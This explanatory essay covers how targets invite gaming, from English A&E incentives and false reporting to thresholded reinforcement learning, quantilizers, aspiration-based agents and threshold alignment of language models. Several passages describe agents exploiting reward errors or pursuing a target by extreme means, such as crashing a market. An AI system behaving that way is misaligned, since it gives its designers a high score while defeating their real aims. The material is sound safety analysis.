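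Later schemes also rewarded performance in a single month. In 2025 the four-hour incentive applied only in March, according to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *March* (2025). HSJ's *Bonus fund led to 'March madness' and possible gaming in A&E* reports a royal college's concern that hospitals may have gamed one such scheme. In March 2026, trusts could earn a share of £80 million if they dealt with 90% of patients at their major departments within four hours and met a standard for 12-hour waits (Royal College of Emergency Medicine, *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'*, 2026). That month the president of the Society for Acute Medicine, which represents hospital doctors who treat urgent cases, warned that such targets can lead hospitals to move patients between areas "simply to manage metrics" (*'Sustained and unsafe pressures with long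 waits normalised'*, 2026).

None of this proves that hospitals gamed the 2026 scheme. The March figure was 2.2 points above the annual average, but waiting times vary with the season, and the College welcomed the slight improvement. Stronger evidence of gaming would be a larger fall in the figure just after the deadline than the season would explain, or worse results in March for patients outside the scheme.

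### Near misses and the end of the year

A laboratory allows a cleaner test of false reporting than a hospital does. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma asked students to make words from sets of letters and report their own scores. Some students had a specific goal, with or without payment for reaching it, and others were told only to do their best. The researchers could secretly compare each report with the student's actual work, so they could detect lying directly instead of inferring it from a cluster in the data.

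In an experiment using a word game, students who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their scores than students told only to do their best. This was true even without payment, and particularly when they had fallen just short. A student one word below the goal needs only a small lie, which may also be easier to excuse. The experiment shows that a goal alone can cause dishonesty, but the students had little at stake, so it doesn't show how often employees would risk their jobs by overstating their results.

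Companies can also change the period in which a result counts. Suppose a salesperson needs 100 sales by the end of December for a bonus and has 96. Five customers plan to buy in January. If a discount persuades them to buy a week earlier, the salesperson gets the bonus, while the company makes no additional sales and earns less on these five. A colleague with only 70 sales has the opposite incentive and may delay December orders to get a good start on next year's quota.

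In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998), Paul Oyer looked for signs that salespeople shift the timing of sales around a deadline. American manufacturers end their financial years in different months, so Oyer could separate the effect of a company's deadline from seasonal effects such as Christmas. Sales tended to be higher at the end of a company's financial year and lower at the start of the next. Salespeople may have brought sales forward to meet the deadline, but working hard before it and resting afterwards would produce much the same pattern.

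Managers can also move profits between years through accounting choices, such as when to recognise an expected loss. In *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (1985), Paul Healy studied plans in which bonuses started above a lower limit on earnings and stopped rising at an upper limit. Managers tended to choose accounting that reduced reported earnings when the company was below the lower limit or above the upper one. In either case, a dollar of profit reported this year adds nothing to the bonus, but the same dollar reported next year might.

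The evidence is firmer for the upper limit. Robert Holthausen, David Larcker and Richard Sloan re-examined the question in 1995 and again found that managers held earnings back once their bonuses had reached the maximum. They found no evidence that managers did this below the lower limit, and suspected that Healy's method had produced his result there.

### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

In 2009 Ordóñez, Schweitzer and two colleagues argued in *Goals Gone Wild* that management scholars had oversold goal setting and underestimated its harm. They blamed specific, challenging goals for narrow attention, excessive risk-taking, dishonesty and weaker interest in the work itself. In one of their examples, the retailer Sears set its car repair staff a sales goal of $147 an hour in the early 1990s, and staff overcharged customers and carried out unnecessary repairs. They wanted managers to treat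 goals like a strong medicine, prescribed selectively and with a warning label.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists most closely associated with goal-setting research, replied in the same journal, asking in their title whether the attackers had "abandoned good scholarship". They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and selective evidence, and argued that the failures came from badly chosen goals and poor management. They also cited the many studies in which goals had improved performance.

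As Jensen had already objected, such studies rarely measure the harm done by gaming. The eye hospital would have looked like a success in a study that counted only new appointments. Locke and Latham's explanation is also hard to test if every failure can be blamed on a badly chosen goal.

The critics' stories have the opposite limitation. The Sears case shows that a sales goal can lead to fraud, but we can't estimate how often that happens from a list of scandals. The English inspections are more useful because they covered many organisations, including those without a scandal. They found gaming in 7% to 33% of trusts, depending on the target and the study. That is too common to blame on a few bad managers, though most trusts were not caught gaming.

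The critics were right that managers should expect side effects, especially when the reward jumps at the target and staff keep the records themselves. The four-hour limit had many side effects but still appears to have saved thousands of lives, because long waits in an emergency department are dangerous. Whether a target does more good than harm depends heavily on how closely the targeted quantity is tied to what people need, so neither side's general position is enough to judge a particular target.

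### Remedies and their record

Audits are the most direct remedy for false reporting. Auditors who spot-checked 41 English trusts in 2002 found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, besides the three cases of deliberate misreporting. An earlier investigation had found nine trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of those nine cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. These were one-off checks, so they can't show whether regular audits would have prevented the false figures.

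The auditors also need to have no stake in whether the target is met. In the Soviet Union, the officials who supervised factories were judged by the same indicators as the factories, and they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. Bevan and Hood noticed a similar temptation in England, where ministers benefited from good figures and had little reason to question them. They recommended visits as well as data checks, since staff often tell inspectors about problems that the figures don't show. Inspectors of American and Australian nursing homes rarely leave without a useful tip-off. A visit might also have uncovered the delayed eye appointments, which an audit of the targeted waiting times would have missed.

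A target range removes the pressure to hit one exact figure, but people can still cluster at its ends. The managers Healy studied had a bonus that rose between two limits, and they changed their behaviour outside those limits. The English evidence includes no test of whether a range leads to less gaming than a single number.

Setting several targets for the same quantity can protect people for whom the first has already been missed, much as the Rotterdam wish-list sets a series of dose goals for one gland. In 2025 NHS England added a target that no more than 10% of emergency patients should wait 12 hours or longer, and hospitals met it in 2025–26. The share had already been 10.1% in March 2024, so the target required little improvement. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2025) proposed stricter rules, under which hospitals would receive awards for four-hour performance only if they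 also did well on 12-hour waits, and any hospital with waits of 24 hours or more would be disqualified.

Adding more measures has limits too. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which important parts of a job are hard to measure. People still shift their effort towards whatever is measured, so neither a few good measures nor many poor ones removes the distortion.

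A government could also keep some details of the measurement secret, just as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Bevan and Hood suggested that the government could publish its procedures in advance and its data afterwards, but leave hospitals uncertain about exactly what it would check and when. If it measured random weeks, a hospital could not plan to bring in extra staff only for the measured period. England's interim targets are for March, however, so every hospital knows the month in advance.

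This remedy has hardly been tried on the English targets. The warehouse experiments on the ratchet effect suggest that people can't exploit a rule they don't understand, but hospitals need to know a standard to organise their work around it. Varying the week of measurement seems safer than hiding the target, because staff still know that patients should leave within four hours. But it doesn't prevent gaming that goes on all year, such as retyping ambulance times.

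Paying without jumps addresses the cause of the clustering. Jensen proposed straight-line pay for company bonuses, and a health service could design its fines in a similar way. Suppose a hospital pays a £200 fine for every patient who stays longer than four hours. Getting a patient out after three hours and 55 minutes instead of four hours and five minutes saves £200, while cutting another patient's stay from 12 hours to six saves nothing. If the hospital instead pays £50 for every hour beyond the fourth, the first change saves about £4 and the second saves £300.

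An hourly charge would still give staff a reason to falsify times, since every minute would have a price, and it would still ignore everything except waiting. Nurses on a busy shift may also find a four-hour limit easier to act on than a price per hour. But Gruber and colleagues' results give a reason to try the charge, because the lives saved seem to have come from shorter waits and not from anything special about four hours. A trial could introduce the hourly charge at some hospitals and keep the fixed limit at others, then compare deaths as well as waiting times.

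## Ranked thresholds in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, such as its position in a maze, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Like the hospital that counted trolleys as beds, an agent can score well in ways its designers did not intend.

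A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. If the action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the program moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next possible actions a′. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With several objectives, every action has several Q values, so the designer needs a rule for comparing them.

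### Cutting values off at a threshold

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, proposed ranked thresholds for comparing policies. Their example was a hungry ass standing between two plates of food. If it eats from one, someone may steal the food on the other, but if it refuses to risk any theft, it will starve. A sensible ass would lose as little food as possible while eating enough to live. Gábor and colleagues therefore capped the value of eating at the amount needed for survival, compared policies first on this capped value, and broke ties by the number of thefts.

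Ranked thresholds in reinforcement learning have been traced to work by Mitten and Sobel on sequential decisions with ordered preferences, rather than to goal programming. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) also traces them to this work, which it calls ordinal dynamic programming.

Their first tests used tic-tac-toe, with avoiding defeat as the first objective and finishing quickly as the second. Depending on the opponent, a program with both objectives avoided defeat in 85% to 100% of the possible games, compared with 73% to 76% for a program with only the first. But the second objective helped mainly by making untried moves look attractive. The program with only the first objective did about as well once the researchers made it try some moves at random.

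The method became known as thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, and Peter Vamplew and colleagues tested it in 2011. For each objective i with threshold τi, the agent compares

min(τi, Qi(s, a))

in order of rank. The last objective has no threshold. Suppose an agent has three actions, with safety ranked above the task.

| Action | Safety | Task | Safety cut off at 0.90 | Safety cut off at 0.96 |
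|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.91 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.80 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.90, A and B tie on safety and the agent chooses B for its higher task value. With a threshold of 0.96, no action is safe enough, so the agent chooses A and the task becomes a redundant goal. A weighted sum could also select B, but only if one unit of safety counted as much as about 545 to 750 units of task value. Designers can easily state "at least 90% safe", but few would know to pick a weight in that range.

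*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that Vamplew and colleagues found thresholds clearly beat weighted sums when most of the efficient solutions were compromises that no weighted sum would select. Weighted sums did better when some rewards arrived before the end of the task, because the thresholded method did not account for rewards already received.

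### A round trip with pirates

A threshold usually applies to the whole outcome, but Q-learning chooses one step at a time. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a small problem, Space Traders, where this mismatch leads to the wrong policy. A ship must deliver goods from planet A to planet B and return with the payment, and it has three ways to travel in each direction.

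| Route | Chance of success, out | Mean time, out | Chance of success, back | Mean time, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The agent should minimise time while completing at least 88% of its round trips. The best of the nine fixed policies is to fly direct to B and return indirectly, with a 90% chance of success and a mean time of 14.5.

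At planet B, however, the Q value for success covers only the return. The direct route back succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the threshold, and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent chooses it even if it has already taken a 10% risk on the way out. Given a direct return, only the indirect route out keeps the overall chance of success above 88%. The agent therefore goes out indirectly and returns directly, which also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 on average.

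Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, trained an agent on this problem 20 times. It learned the best policy in one run and the slower one in 13. Four runs ended with the indirect route both ways, and two ended with a policy that misses the threshold. Reducing the size of the updates during training made the estimates steadier, but all 20 runs settled on the slower policy.

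They also tried three repairs on the original problem and two variants. In one variant, the direct route out passes through an extra state. In the other, the travel times are swapped, so the best policy is to take the indirect route out and the direct route back. The table shows how many of 20 runs found the best policy when updates shrank over time.

| Repair | Original | Extra state | Swapped times |
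|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise each failed trip | 20 | 0 | not reported |
| Add average results over all trips | 20 | not reported | 0 |
| Choose the whole policy before leaving | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The penalty worked on the original problem because the agent at B could tell from the average penalty how risky the way out had been. The extra state delayed the penalty, so the agent lacked this information when it reached B. Choosing whole policies avoids the problem, but the number of policies grows too fast with the number of states. Two states with three actions each give nine policies, and 20 such states give about 3.5 billion.

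#### Small errors near the threshold

Noise remains a problem even when the agent compares whole policies. With updates of constant size, the third repair found the best policy in only 14, 10 and 13 of 20 runs on the three versions, in the order of the table. In one run, a lucky streak briefly made taking the direct route both ways look best, although that policy succeeds only 81% of the time.

A small estimation error near a threshold can cause a large loss, whereas in a weighted sum it can cause only a small one. Suppose action C's true safety value were 0.89. An overestimate of 0.01 would make it count as safe enough, and the agent would then choose it for its task value of 100. Ranked linear programs have a similar weakness when a top-ranked target lies at the edge of what is possible.

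#### What an average can hide

Ding and colleagues applied the 88% threshold to the average over many trips and considered only fixed policies. If the agent may vary its policy at random, it can do better on paper. It could teleport out and return indirectly on four trips out of five, and use the indirect route both ways on the fifth. The average chance of success would be

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 100% = 88%,

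and the mean time would fall to 11.2. But on 80% of the trips, the crew would leave with only an 85% chance of getting back.

That may suit a company with a large fleet but would not suit the crew. Ding and colleagues make the same distinction with medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own result, not the average. A designer therefore has to specify whether a threshold applies to the average or to every case. An average side-effect score of 5 meets a limit of 10 even if one patient in ten has a score of 50 and the rest have none.

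### An agent that never reaches the exit

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure that doesn't depend on chance. Their agent's first priority is to reach the exit of a maze, and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. It receives a reward of 1 at the exit, and the threshold is also 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the exit is worth 1 on the last step, 0.9 on the step before and 0.81 before that. Only the last step meets the threshold. Everywhere else the agent still has to raise the first value, so it takes the shortest route and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action is worth 1 as long as the agent could still reach the exit later, so all actions meet the threshold and the agent can avoid the bad tiles by never leaving. Tercan and Prabhu think earlier tests missed this because their second objective was to finish quickly, which pushed the agent towards the exit anyway.

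Tercan and Prabhu's repair adjusts the policy directly instead of learning a value for each action. It finds the change that would most improve the highest-ranked unmet goal, then alters that change so that it doesn't harm the goals above. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. Raising the first number helps the top goal, while the second goal improves fastest in the direction (−1, 1). That direction would harm the top goal, so a simple correction uses (0, 1) instead. But a finite step in that direction can still harm the top goal if its curve bends downwards. The repair therefore tilts the direction slightly towards the top goal, for example by 10 degrees to (0.17, 0.98).

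The repaired method was run ten times on each of two maze problems, and a run counted as successful if the policy worked in 90 of 100 trials. Seven runs succeeded when avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, and four succeeded when reaching the exit came first. This improves on the old method, which fails on both problems, but a designer would still need to train several agents and test each one. In a third problem, with six objectives, the agent had to find a particular fruit in a branching tree. The old method failed there too, as did the simple correction without the tilt.

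### Tolerances in place of thresholds

When nobody knows what results are achievable, a designer can set a tolerance below the best result instead of a fixed threshold. Tercan and Prabhu compare a tolerance, "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could", with a threshold, "in 30 minutes". In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Li and Czarnecki described the thresholded method for self-driving cars and switched to tolerances, partly because thresholds require accurate Q values.

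*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents a family of methods based on tolerances. In one version, the agent keeps the actions whose first Q value is within the tolerance of the best, then filters those by the second Q value in the same way, and so on. In the earlier example, with a tolerance of 0.05 on safety, the agent keeps A and B, then chooses B.

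They proved that this version finds the correct ranked policy under certain conditions, including that the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. The safety values of A and B differ by 0.04, so any tolerance small enough to meet this condition selects A, and the tolerance that selects B is too large for the guarantee to apply. Tercan and Prabhu object that the method therefore handles strict ranking but does not let the designer treat all results above a level as equal.

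For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for the two most important objectives. The loss in total reward on each is at most

tolerance/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the total loss can reach 100 times the tolerance, because the agent may lose up to the tolerance at every step. A designer who allows a loss of 0.05 per decision could therefore lose 5 over a whole run.

Skalse and colleagues compared several ranked versions with methods that maximise reward under a fixed safety limit. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, most methods learned to stay in the safe region, and one ranked version earned the most reward among those that did. In a grid with unsafe squares, that version was the safest but earned no reward. Two other ranked versions earned the most reward there and were about as safe as two of the three rival methods.

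In the last test, a car had to cross a busy junction, with avoiding collisions ranked first. None of the methods learned to avoid collisions, and all incurred about the same penalties as a car acting at random, but they still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but I think a designer who ranked safety first would rather training stopped with a warning. Goal programs that treat legal limits as goals have the same drawback, because they return a solution even when the limits can't be met.

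### The safety case for aiming at a level

Some researchers see targets as a way to make powerful agents less dangerous. A reward is usually an imperfect measure of what people want, and searching for the highest score tends to find the cases where the measure is most wrong. Suppose a program can choose among 1,000 plans, and a harmful one has the highest score because of an error in the reward. A program that maximises the score will choose that plan, while one that picks at random from the 200 plans above a target has a 0.5% chance of choosing it.

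However, this safety comes from the random choice, which a target alone doesn't require. If the task is to earn $1 million on the stock market, a plan that crashes the market and earns $1 million meets the target as well as a harmless plan. A program told to make success as likely as possible would be maximising again, and might take drastic steps to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%. The ranked methods above also leave the last objective without a threshold, so any error in measuring safety leaves the agent free to pursue the task by extreme means.

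#### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to control the random choice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Taylor's work for a 2016 workshop and gave the example of a program that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary behavior. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the 1,000 plans are equally likely under that distribution, the harmful plan has a 1% chance of being chosen when q is 10% and a 10% chance when q is 1%.

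A smaller q gives better results on the measured reward but less protection. The protection also depends on the base distribution, since behavior that is already dangerous remains so. Risks also add up over time. If each decision independently carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions is 63%.

#### Aspiration-based agents

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that does not maximize any objective. The designer chooses several measures and an aspiration set, which is a region of acceptable values for their expected totals. For example, the set might require ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €10. The agent succeeds if its expected totals lie anywhere in the region.

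To avoid the Space Traders mistake, the agent updates its aspiration after every step. Suppose it should reach an expected total of 6 on one measure. An action adds 2 and then leads to one of two states with equal probability. From the first state, the agent can expect to add between 0 and 4, depending on its policy, and from the second between 2 and 10. Overall, the action allows an expected total between 3 and 9, and 6 is halfway between them. The agent therefore aims for the halfway point in whichever state follows, which is 2 in the first and 6 in the second. The expected total is

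2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.

With several measures, the regions have complicated shapes. The algorithm approximates them using one more reference policy than there are measures, so it needn't compare every policy. It guarantees success if the aspiration is attainable, but it works only in environments where no state ever recurs and, unlike Q-learning, requires a complete model of the environment.

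The guarantee covers only averages. In the example, the expected total is 4 after the first state and 8 after the second, so a designer who needed 6 every time would not get it. The aspiration set also doesn't constrain the means unless one of the measures captures them. Dima and colleagues respond that many actions will usually keep the aspiration within reach, so the agent can apply separate safety criteria that favour cautious ones. Whether it avoids extreme means then depends on how good those criteria are.

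### Good enough answers from a language model

Researchers have also applied thresholds to large language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) cites Simon's satisficing and introduces SITAlign, a method that makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping them harmless enough. The researchers had a small language model answer test questions and a second model score the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so −12 was a natural threshold.

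A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step SITAlign considers ten possible tokens and estimates how helpful (H) and how harmless (S) the finished answer would be after each. It then multiplies each token's original probability by

exp[(H + λS)/β],

where β controls how far the method may depart from the original model. The software sets λ to zero if the expected harmlessness already meets the threshold, and otherwise raises it. Suppose β = 1 and two tokens start with equal probabilities. The first has H = 2 and S = −14, and the second has H = 1 and S = −11. With λ = 0, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second. With λ = 0.5, the second is 1.6 times as likely as the first. λ is therefore a weight, but the software works it out from the threshold at every token.

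On questions designed to test safety, SITAlign beat a method that maximises a weighted sum by 22.3% on helpfulness. Helpfulness was measured by how often GPT-4 rated a method's answers at least as good as those of a baseline model. In a test with a threshold on humour, the margin was about 10%. The weighted method scored higher on the objectives for which SITAlign had only a threshold. Raising the harmlessness threshold made SITAlign's answers less helpful and slightly more harmless, until the gain in harmlessness levelled off.

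Some of SITAlign's advantage may come from favouring helpfulness more, which a user of the weighted method could also have done. GPT-4 both helped to set the threshold and judged the results. The threshold applies to an estimate of the expected score, so individual answers can fall below it. Even among answers above it, almost one in ten could be harmful by GPT-4's judgement, which may be tolerable for rude jokes but not for instructions on making a weapon. The researchers leave open whether thresholds stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. Finding out would directly test the safety argument for targets.
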